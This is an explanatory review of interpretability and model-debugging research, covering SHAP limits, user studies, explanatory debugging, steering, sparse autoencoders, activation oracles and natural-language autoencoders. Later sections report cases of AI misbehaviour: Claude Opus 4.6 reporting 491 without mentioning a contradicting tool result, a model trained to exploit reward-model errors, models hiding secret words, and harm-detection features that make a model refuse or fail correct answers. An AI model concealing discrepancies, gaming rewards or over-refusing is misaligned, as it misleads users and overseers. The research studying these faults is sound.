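Developers often want to know how a model's output would change if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that developers cannot, in general, infer this from SHAP or integrated gradients, so even a careful reader of SHAP values can go wrong. The theorem applies to any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits it assigns to features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, in a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's credit depends only on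 that feature's own effect.

For example, a loan model might use only income and have an average score of 0.5. If an applicant also scores 0.5, completeness requires income to have a credit of 0.5 − 0.5, or zero. But a slightly higher income could raise the applicant's score to 0.7 or lower it to 0.3. The credit is zero in both cases because it compares the applicant's score with the average and does not depend on the scores of slightly richer or poorer applicants.

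Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this can happen with any number of features. For any combination of credit and behaviour near the input, some model has both. The proof requires that the baseline include some values outside the range of changes the developer cares about, and that the type of model be flexible enough to represent piecewise linear functions. Neural networks normally meet both conditions.

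Now consider any rule for using the credits to decide between two hypotheses, such as "raising income helps" and "raising income hurts". Its specificity is the lowest probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, over all models for which it is true. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

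Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule based on the credits alone can guarantee a better result.

This result concerns the worst case, and networks trained in practice might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the attributions showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The image tests are less relevant to debugging because they concerned individual pixels, whereas developers look at whole regions of a heat map.

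The theorem does not invalidate SHAP's arithmetic, so a credit of 0.4 can still correctly describe how an output differs from the average. The theorem also does not apply to every model, since the usual methods describe a linear model correctly. Gradients also reliably show the effect of a small enough change.

A developer can also change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes when there is a known limit on how quickly the output can change. Suppose the output can change by no more than the feature does, and the developer wants to detect a 1% change in the output when a feature varies by up to 5%. By their formula, the chance that n random tests all miss the effect is at most 0.6ⁿ, or about 8% for five tests. Varying ten pixels together takes roughly 20,000 tests for similar reliability because there are so many combinations. A developer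 who already suspects a particular mark in the image can avoid most of these tests by erasing the whole mark at once.

### Data scientists and their charts

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether data scientists using interpretability tools noticed common problems with data and models. The researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they regularly faced. They then built six such problems into an exercise with 1994 census data, in which a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Eleven other data scientists explored the data and the model, six with plots from a GAM and five with SHAP charts for a set of boosted decision trees. The participants had a printed tutorial and answered questions that touched on each problem. The researchers counted a problem as noticed if a participant expressed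 any confusion or suspicion about it, or said it needed more testing.

| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| The data were from 1994, but the model was for use today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| For 10% of high earners, the average age of 38 had replaced the real age | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns held the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
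| Working hours were in arbitrary groups, such as 30 to 60 a week | 3 of 11 |
| Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |

Participants did best on the problems for which they least needed the charts. For the problem of changed data, they were asked directly whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work well now, which they could answer without looking at an explanation. No more than four people noticed any of the problems that they had to find in the charts or the data. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

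Some participants used the charts to rationalise anomalies in the data. The false ages produced a sharp peak in predicted income at age 38, and one person wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Two participants largely stopped relying on the tool, one after realising that they did not understand how it calculated the scores.

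Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the explanations so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. They also rated the model's readiness for use about as highly as the other participants did. Across the whole survey, around two thirds of participants rated its readiness above neutral. One person who saw the rearranged charts justified the result with an invented story about an educated, married employee.

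Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score axis in the explanation of a single prediction, and 55% did not understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers.

People using GAM plots read their charts more accurately than people using SHAP, felt more confident that they understood them and found the task less demanding. They were also more sceptical of the model when the explanations were nonsensical. The GAM was just as accurate as the boosted trees on these data (90.7% against 90.4%), so a team would have lost no accuracy by choosing it. But the two tools drew their charts differently, so the study can't separate the benefit of an additive model from the benefit of a clearer display.

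People who had used machine learning for longer also read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. These links came from analyses that the researchers had not planned, and some were weak. The correlation between experience and confidence in the explanations was only −0.17. One participant with two months of experience worried about the peak in the late thirties, while another with four years saw no warning signs in the nonsensical charts.

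### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

Teams might hope to solve these problems with a model simple enough for anyone to follow. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some people could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predictions. The predictions were the same in almost every case, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

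In the first experiment, 998 people guessed the model's prediction before seeing it, which directly tests simulatability. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups. The group that did worst could see all eight weights, so showing more of a model did not always help people predict it.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model valued it far too highly because it gave so much weight to bathrooms. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's price than people who could not. The researchers had expected that seeing the weights would help people notice the error more often. A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole United States, produced the same result.

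This complicates the idea that a developer mainly needs to predict what a model will do. Someone can know that the model will add $350,000 for a third bathroom and still not ask whether a tiny flat should have three. To recognise a failure, they also need to look at the input closely enough to form their own idea of the right answer. The participants were members of the public, and a developer looking for faults would probably be more suspicious. But the survey by Kaur and colleagues suggests that people with machine learning experience can also accept odd results too easily.

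### Interfaces that prompt people to check

The harm disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated the price of every flat themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that this made people pay more attention to each flat and meant they had their own figure in front of them instead of a guess at the model's. The third experiment also differed from the first two in other ways, so this comparison alone can't establish why the harm disappeared.

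In the fourth experiment, some people saw a message pointing out that a flat had an unusual combination of features. Without the message, people who could see the weights were again worse at correcting the model's mistakes than people who could not. With it, the two groups did equally well, and both corrected the mistakes better. Because the researchers assigned the message at random, this is good evidence that a warning can get people to check. However, the message appeared only on flats that the model had overpriced. A real tool would have to find unusual inputs automatically, and people might ignore its warnings if many were false alarms.

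An attribution tool could use both ideas by asking developers to write down which features they expect to matter before it shows them the chart, and by warning them when an input is unlike most of the training data. One reason to ask first came from a data scientist in the study by Kaur and colleagues, who said it was hard to evaluate what the tool showed without a hypothesis. The data scientist also wanted to ask the tool follow-up questions, and Mohammadzadeh's interface for covering parts of an image offers one way to do that.

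## Correcting a model through its explanations

A heat map may show that a classifier relies on a scanner's mark, but the developer still has to work out which change to the data or training would fix this. Explanatory debugging is meant to let people correct a model through its explanations. The system shows the reasons for a decision, the person edits them, and the model changes immediately. This helps with both of Norman's gulfs, because the person can see the model's state and change it in the same place.

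Todd Kulesza and colleagues developed the idea for people without training in machine learning. A spam filter or a music recommender adapts to one person, and often only that person can tell when it is wrong.

### Whether understanding improves corrections

In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) built AutoCoder, a program that learns to label segments of interview transcripts with codes such as "seeking information". All four versions listed the words and punctuation behind each prediction, and users could delete these reasons or add their own. One version added detail about the program's logic, such as which absent words had mattered. Another added detail about its output, with a pie chart of its confidence and a bar showing how often it used each code. A third had both sets of additions, and the fourth had neither.

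Seventy-four people tried two versions each. Only the version with extra detail about the output led to a significant improvement. Its F1 scores averaged 18% higher than when the program learned from the users' labels alone, although individual results ranged from 33% lower to 204% higher. With the other three versions, many corrections did more harm than good. Users found the explanations about absent words especially confusing, so a fuller explanation of the logic did not help them.

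The team then tested understanding more directly in *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), in which 62 people spent five days adjusting internet radio stations, for instance by telling the recommender to prefer garage rock. About half had an extra 15 minutes of teaching on how the recommender chose songs, and they did better on a test of how it worked, both immediately and five days later. The others did not learn how it worked by using it, but their average confidence that they understood it rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7.

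People with sounder mental models were no more satisfied with their stations, and no more likely to feel that adjusting them had been worth the effort. Those whose mental models improved most over the five days found the effort more worthwhile, but the improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in participants' answers. Musical taste has no right answer, so the study could not measure whether anyone's corrections were good.

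In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues asked what an explanation should contain. They called an explanation sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system. Their recommender combined 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed some of the real trees, and the least sound showed a one-question tree that roughly imitated them.

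Three of the four participants with the best mental models had received explanations that were both highly sound and highly complete. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness, but the three participants who trusted their explanations least had received complete, unsound ones. The study had only 17 participants across four versions, so these findings are suggestive at most. It also measured only understanding, not corrections.

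### How EluciDebug works

These results shaped EluciDebug, which Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) describe in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. It looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. The classifier is naive Bayes, which treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. Its score for a folder c is

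score(c) = P(c) · Π P(w | c)ᶠ

P(c) is the proportion of labelled messages in the folder, P(w | c) is the probability of the word w in that folder, and f is the number of times w occurs in the new message. Dividing each score by the sum of both scores gives the probability of each folder.

This method is simple enough for the interface to show nearly all of it. A word cloud displays the words that affected a message's classification, coloured by the folder they favour and sized by how strongly they favour it. A chart below compares the sizes of the folders. Another panel lists every word the classifier uses (ten at first), with a bar for each folder showing the word's probability in that folder. Users can add or remove words and drag the bars up or down.

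To see what dragging a bar does, we need the formula for a word's probability:

P(w | c) = (p_wc + F_wc) / Σ (p_xc + F_xc)

F_wc is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's labelled messages, and the sum is over every word x the classifier uses. The term p_wc adds imaginary occurrences, normally one per word, so that a word missing from a folder does not get a probability of zero. Dragging a bar up increases p_wc. If the user later labels more messages and F_wc grows, EluciDebug increases p_wc in proportion so that the edit does not gradually lose its influence.

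The program reclassifies every message after each edit. Arrows show where its confidence rose or fell, and a grey background marks messages that changed folders. An undo button reverses any number of edits to the words.

### One edit to a classifier with three words

Suppose the classifier uses only three words and the folders hold equal numbers of messages, so P(c) makes no difference. With one imaginary occurrence per word, the probabilities are:

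| Word | Occurrences in hockey | Occurrences in baseball | P(word given hockey) | P(word given baseball) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| puck | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Chicago | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| season | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A message about hockey contains "puck" and "Chicago" once each. Its score is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for hockey and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for baseball, so the classifier wrongly chooses baseball with a probability of 56%. The user knows that "puck" should be enough to identify the message as hockey, and drags the word's hockey bar up until p is 11 instead of 1. The probability of "puck" in hockey rises to (11 + 1)/20, or 0.6, while that of "Chicago" falls to 0.1. The hockey score is now 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the classifier chooses hockey with a probability of 55%.

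The probability of "Chicago" in hockey has dropped from 0.2 to 0.1, because the probabilities in a folder must add up to 1. "Season" has dropped too, from 0.6 to 0.3, which is below its 0.4 in baseball. A message containing only "season" therefore moves from hockey to baseball, although the user never edited that word. The grey background would show this, and the user could undo the edit and try a smaller one. Setting p to 4 puts both messages in hockey, each with a probability of 54%.

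Even after the smaller edit, the classifier still treats "Chicago" as evidence of baseball, probably because of who happened to write the first few messages. The edit also raised the probability of baseball for a message containing only "Chicago" from 71% to 76%. Such side effects are unusually large with only three words, since ten imaginary occurrences would hardly matter among thousands of real ones. But the example shows how a correction can fix the case the user is looking at by outweighing a bad reason instead of removing it.

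### What EluciDebug's users achieved

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience half an hour to make the classifier as accurate as possible. The classifier started with ten labelled messages, and participants could label another 1,185. Forty people used EluciDebug, while 37 used a version that had no explanations and only let them label messages.

| | EluciDebug | Labelling only |
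|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the classifier people were using | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 after retraining on every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

On average, EluciDebug's users also added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times. Each of their actions raised F1 about twice as much as an action in the other group, which only labelled messages. This would be useful when labelled examples are scarce, as when someone sets up a folder for a new project. But when the researchers retrained the classifiers on all the words, the other group's classifiers did better, because that group had labelled almost four times as many messages. A team that can get labels easily may do better to collect them.

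The difference in understanding came mostly from words with no obvious link to the topic, on which EluciDebug's users scored 6.8 out of 8 and the others 2.8. But only EluciDebug's users could see a list of important words during this test, so the score partly measures whether people could read the display rather than what they had learned about the classifier. Few people in either group realised that folder size mattered, even though EluciDebug showed it beside every prediction. People who understood the classifier better also tended to produce more accurate ones, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

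### Telling a neural network what to ignore

A neural network has no bar to drag for each word or pixel, because the effect of one pixel depends on many weights and on the other pixels. One solution is to turn the person's correction into part of the training objective. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let people mark the parts of an input that should not matter, then train the network to minimise

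L = Σ −log(probability of the correct class) + λ₁ Σ (Aₙd · gₙd)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term rewards right answers, and the last keeps the weights θ small. In the middle term, Aₙd is 1 if someone has marked part d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The gradient gₙd measures how much a small change to that part would alter the sum of the logarithms of the class probabilities. The middle term therefore penalises the network for being sensitive to anything in a marked region. For the pneumonia classifier, the team would mark the corner of each X-ray.

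The logarithms help because ordinary gradient maps can fade when a network is confident. With two classes, let s be the difference between the network's raw scores for them, and p the probability of one class. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of s, while the gradient of the summed logarithms is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of s. When p is 0.99, these factors have sizes of 0.0099 and 0.98. The penalty still vanishes when the network is exactly undecided, at p = 0.5.

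Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate on the training images and 55% accurate on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level of a network trained on digits without squares.

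λ₁ is hard to choose because the usual method is to pick the value that does best on validation data, which normally contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. If λ₁ is much too large, the right answers have too little effect on training for the network to do better than guessing. The penalty covers only small changes to a marked region, so the pneumonia team would still need to test the network by erasing whole marks.

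When people don't know what to mark, the method can train one network, mark whatever it was most sensitive to, and train another that has to rely on something else. On the digits, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy. An expert can then choose among several networks that give similar answers for different reasons, although there is no guarantee that any of the reasons will be good.

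### Switching off learned features

Marking regions one example at a time takes a lot of work. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) instead lets people edit the features a network has learned. The paper's text classifiers had 30 features in the layer before the output. For each feature, FIND displays a word cloud of the phrases that activate it most strongly. People say which class the phrases suggest, if any, and can switch off a feature that is irrelevant or supports the wrong class.

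The classifier normally calculates its class probabilities as softmax(Wf + b), where f is the list of feature values and W holds the weight of each feature for each class. FIND changes this to

softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Q starts as a matrix of ones the same size as W, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Setting a feature's column in Q to zero removes that feature's influence on the prediction for every input. FIND then retrains the output layer on the original data while keeping the features fixed.

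Human edits improved classifiers trained on biased data and classifiers used on a different kind of text from their training data. FIND did better with obvious faults, such as gender bias in a detector of abusive language, than with subtle ones, such as differences between reviews of different types of product. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) suggest that summaries of a whole model can hide details that explanations of single predictions would show. If a second feature has partly learned the same shortcut, retraining on the original data can also lead the output layer to give that feature more weight.

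### Steering language models

Developers can make a similar edit to a language model while it runs. If they have found a direction v in the activations at some layer that corresponds to a concept, they can change the activation h to

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. The weights stay the same, so the edit is easy to reverse. If the model uses another direction, u, for something unrelated, the edit also changes the activation along u by α(u · v), which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. Stronger steering produces larger side effects, and later layers can spread them further.

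Anthropic measured the effects of steering features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet in *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024). Moderate steering could change the model's bias scores with little loss of general ability, while stronger steering made the model less capable. Some features also affected kinds of bias that their labels did not mention, so the text that activates a feature is an unreliable guide to what steering it will do.

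A sparse autoencoder is a network that separates a model's activations into features. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien and colleagues used one to strengthen features linked to refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model became better at resisting attempts to get harmful answers but did worse on standard tests, including questions with no apparent connection to refusal.

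*AxBench* (2025) compared steering with describing the desired concept in the prompt, using two of Google's Gemma 2 models. An answer scored well only if it expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. Prompting beat all the steering methods. These three tests used older models, and the side effects may be larger or smaller in current ones. A developer who steers a model should still measure its performance on unrelated tasks at several values of α, since checking only the target behaviour would have missed the damage in Phi-3 Mini.

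### When people give wrong corrections

The 2010 experiment showed that users can make a model worse, and a confident expert could do the same. But corrections from ordinary people can help on average when the task is easy. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments, each with 180 people. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a naive Bayes classifier had sorted into hockey and baseball. Half the participants saw the three most influential words highlighted. Independently of this, a third could suggest important words, a third could correct the labels, and a third could give no feedback. The researchers applied the feedback only after the session.

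In Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiments, word suggestions raised the accuracy of a weak classifier from 76.5% to 86.2%, and label corrections raised it to 83.6%. A better classifier improved only from 94.4% to 95.8% with word suggestions and 95.1% with label corrections. In both experiments, seeing the explanations changed these results by less than 0.2 percentage points. Because EluciDebug gave users explanations and editing controls together, this finding raises the possibility that the controls produced most of its gain in accuracy. But the explanations Smith-Renner and colleagues tested were very limited, highlighting just three words, and participants never saw the effect of a correction. Seeing that effect is central to explanatory debugging.

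Several methods can limit the damage from bad corrections. EluciDebug lets people undo them. Ross and colleagues penalise the model for using marked regions instead of deleting those regions, partly because the marks may be imprecise. For FIND, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues combined ten people's answers about each feature. None of this helps if most people share a mistaken belief, so a team also needs test data that the correction did not influence.

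Good corrections may still fail to generalise. FIND cites earlier work in which improvements to individual predictions together worsened overall performance, and gives this as one reason for editing features instead. Editing a feature avoids fitting the model to one example, but it affects every input that uses the feature, including those where the feature helped.

It is also unclear how well people can correct models on harder tasks. Of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed, 13 involved classifying single texts, and only two used pre-trained language models. Four simulated human feedback instead of collecting it from people.

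### Faults that users cannot fix

With the weak classifier, Smith-Renner and colleagues found that explanations increased frustration and reduced trust, while the chance to give feedback did the opposite. People who saw explanations but could not give feedback had the worst experience, so the researchers recommend offering explanations and feedback together.

Their results only partly support the idea that people are frustrated because they cannot fix a fault they can see. If that were the cause, explanations should have increased frustration more among people who could not give feedback, but the study found no significant difference of this kind. Participants mostly complained that the classifier was poor. Frustration with a bad model may even be useful to a developer, who needs to know that it is bad. With the better classifier, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration,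 but people who had to suggest words without seeing an explanation trusted it less than people who neither suggested words nor saw explanations.

Many participants also expected the weak classifier to improve by itself. Of those who could not give feedback, 53% predicted that it would now correctly classify an email it had got wrong earlier. One explained that it would learn from its mistakes. An interface that accepts corrections should therefore show whether the model has changed, or users may stop checking for a fault that is still there.

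## Reading a model's internal activations

EluciDebug could display nearly all of its classifier, but a large language model is too big to display this way. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces an activation for every token at every layer. If a model has 60 layers and each activation contains 5,000 numbers, a 1,000-token prompt produces 300 million numbers.

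Some of these numbers carry information that never reaches the output, such as a guess about who the user is. A developer who could read them might find out why a model gave a strange answer without trying hundreds of variations of the prompt. Four methods turn activations into something readable:

| Method | What goes in | What the method computes | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One activation | The model's own final step, applied early | Tokens ranked by probability |
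| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | One activation | A sum of a few learned features | Feature labels, each with a strength |
| Activation oracle | One or more activations and a question | A language model's answer to the question | A word or a sentence |
| Natural-language autoencoder (NLA) | One activation | A description from which a second model can rebuild the activation | A few short paragraphs |

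### Words and labelled features

A language model ends its calculation by multiplying its last activation by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and converting the resulting scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(Wh)

For example, given the prompt "The capital of the country that contains Munich is", the lens might rank "Germany" first halfway through the model and "Berlin" first near the end. This would suggest that the model identifies the country before the city. The method needs no training and takes very little compute. But it assumes that earlier layers represent information in the same way as the last one, and where they don't, the ranking can be meaningless.

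Newer versions estimate how information changes on its way through the model. The Jacobian lens uses a table (a Jacobian) of how a small change to each number in one activation would affect the numbers later in the model, averaged over many positions in many texts. Some positions give very noisy results, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activations into clusters, calculate a table for each cluster and mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. Their version more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but it still reports single tokens, and no single token can express an idea like "the user is probably not a native speaker".

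An SAE has a vocabulary of its own. It converts an activation h into a long list of feature strengths f, then uses them to rebuild the activation as ĥ:

f = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a basic SAE, training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term rewards rebuilding the activation accurately, and the second penalises active features, so almost all strengths are zero for any one token. If an activation were three times one feature's direction plus twice another's, the developer would see two labels, perhaps "Russian language" at strength 3 and "medical question" at 2, instead of 5,000 numbers.

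A person or a language model labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. The description may not fit the texts that activate the feature less strongly, a weakness it shares with descriptions of error clusters.

Changing a feature gives better evidence of what it does than reading its label. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used learned features to investigate a failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. They found that harm-detection features were interacting with a refusal feature and preventing the model from drawing on the correct option. Weakening the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. These results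 are preliminary, but they connect the failure to a named part of the model by experiment.

### Putting questions to an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt. The developer writes a question, such as whether a review is positive, and puts one placeholder token in the prompt for each activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert the activations near the start of the oracle's calculation. If v is an activation from the model under investigation and h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, they replace h with

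h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

The scaling gives the inserted activation the same length as h, so the oracle can read activations from different layers without adjustment.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, such as to talk like a pirate. Others asked for yes-or-no judgements about a text. In a third task, the oracle received the activations of some tokens and had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Training an oracle for a model with 70 billion parameters took 90 hours on a single high-end GPU, which is little computation by the standards of the field.

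The researchers then tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. The oracle had not been trained on activations from models with secrets, so what it had learned was fairly general.

A developer who asks whether a model took the user for a Russian speaker may get "yes" because that answer is plausible, regardless of what the activation contains. The developer also has to think of asking about Russian.

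### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in text without being given a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two copies of the model being investigated. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from the description alone.

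If h is the activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstruction, training minimises the loss

L = average of |h − AR(z)|²

The average is over many activations and the descriptions the verbalizer writes for them. The reconstructor learns by supervised training, since the correct answer is always available. The verbalizer learns through reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

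The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced h̄ would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. Because the formula squares the distances, these scores can make the reconstructions seem more accurate than they are. At an FVE of 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be for h̄, so the typical distance is still √0.3, or about 55%, as large.

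The loss measures only how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original, so the text doesn't have to be true. If the verbalizer wrote "Tuesday" whenever an activation represented Russian, and the reconstructor had learned to turn "Tuesday" back into that activation, the loss would be zero. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this mainly by how they start training. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Before reinforcement learning, they train the verbalizer to write these lists from activations and the reconstructor to produce activations from the lists. During reinforcement learning, a penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from readable text. These measures encourage text that sounds like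 an explanation, but they can't guarantee that the explanation is true, since the starting examples are one model's guesses about another.

There is some evidence that the words in the descriptions carry their ordinary meaning. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly, though these changes would probably have broken a private code. This test can't establish that a description is accurate, because a false description is still false when paraphrased. The FVE is also a poor guide to accuracy. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions contained information that the researchers expected to find in the activation.

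### English prompts and Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in training sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Anthropic's researchers used an NLA to look for the cause.

One of the prompts that received a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The NLA's descriptions also referred to Russian at tokens before that word, and they suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker.

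To see whether this was a general pattern, the researchers examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions began mentioning the language the model eventually used well before it wrote anything in that language. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was not just bringing up foreign languages at random.

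The researchers now had to explain why a model would learn to infer a user's native language from such slight clues. They suspected a mistake in the fine-tuning data. If someone had translated a Russian prompt into English but left the answer in Russian, the model would have to learn to produce Russian after an English prompt. It could predict which English prompts had Russian answers only from signs of where the user came from. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

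The fault was in the pairing of prompts and answers, and each half of a faulty pair could look fine by itself. Finding these pairs strongly supports the explanation, because the researchers had made a specific prediction that could have failed. A stronger test would be to train without the faulty pairs and check whether the switching stops. The next section covers ways to search for such data without access to activations.

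### A tool result that the model ignored

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code execution tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had given a different result. This report was misleading, and a developer would want to know why the model gave it. The model could have overlooked the tool's result, trusted its own arithmetic more or set out to deceive the user.

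According to the NLA's descriptions, the model worked out 491 while reading the problem and later went back to this answer instead of the tool's. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone.

They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to one output. The basic calculation multiplies a feature's strength by the gradient of the output's score with respect to that feature. For example, an "ends in 91" feature with a strength of 3 and a gradient of 0.4 has an estimated contribution of 1.2, while an "ends in 92" feature with a strength of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 has one of 0.6. The graph shows features as points and their effects on one another as arrows,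 so a developer can trace the arrows back from the output.

In the real graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was processing the problem, before it called the tool. An "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's result. Both affected the final answer, so the model had not overlooked the result, but the earlier features had more influence.

The graph supports the NLA's account of where 491 came from. It gives much less support to the conclusion about deception, which depends on the NLA's descriptions and on where in the transcript they mention deception. The system prompt also told the model that users could not see tool results, although it asked for accurate reports. A developer could remove the statement about tool results and see whether the model then mentions the discrepancy.

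### Invented details

The descriptions in these cases also contained false statements. For a two-line poem about a rabbit, an NLA described a phrase about wearing a white jacket that was not in the poem. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied these confabulations by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the original text. Claims about the general theme were more likely to be true than those about names or quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text, as the Korean chronicle was. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true than those that appeared once. Repetition isn't independent confirmation, though, because neighbouring activations come from nearly the same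 text and could lead the verbalizer to the same mistake.

The researchers also deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims worsened it more than deleting irrelevant ones. A wrong detail on the right subject can evidently help the reconstructor, so training can reward the verbalizer for including it. But the proportion of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, so training does not seem to have made the problem worse. For a single description, the results were too noisy to separate true claims from false ones.

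All of this concerns statements about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Developers care more about statements such as "the model suspects a test", which they can't check directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading the descriptions for themes and looking for independent evidence before fully trusting them.

Activation oracles have similar problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted the oracles' test scores by up to 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about making brand names memorable. They found oracles' mistakes harder to recognise than those of NLAs, because an oracle can base a false answer on the wording of the question. They had trained these oracles themselves on a single narrow dataset, so others may do better.

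### What the readers miss

An SAE can only detect concepts for which it has learned features, and it tends to miss those that are rare in its training data. In one test, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An SAE trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a reward model. A developer using it would have seen the chocolate habit but not what connected it to the model's other odd habits.

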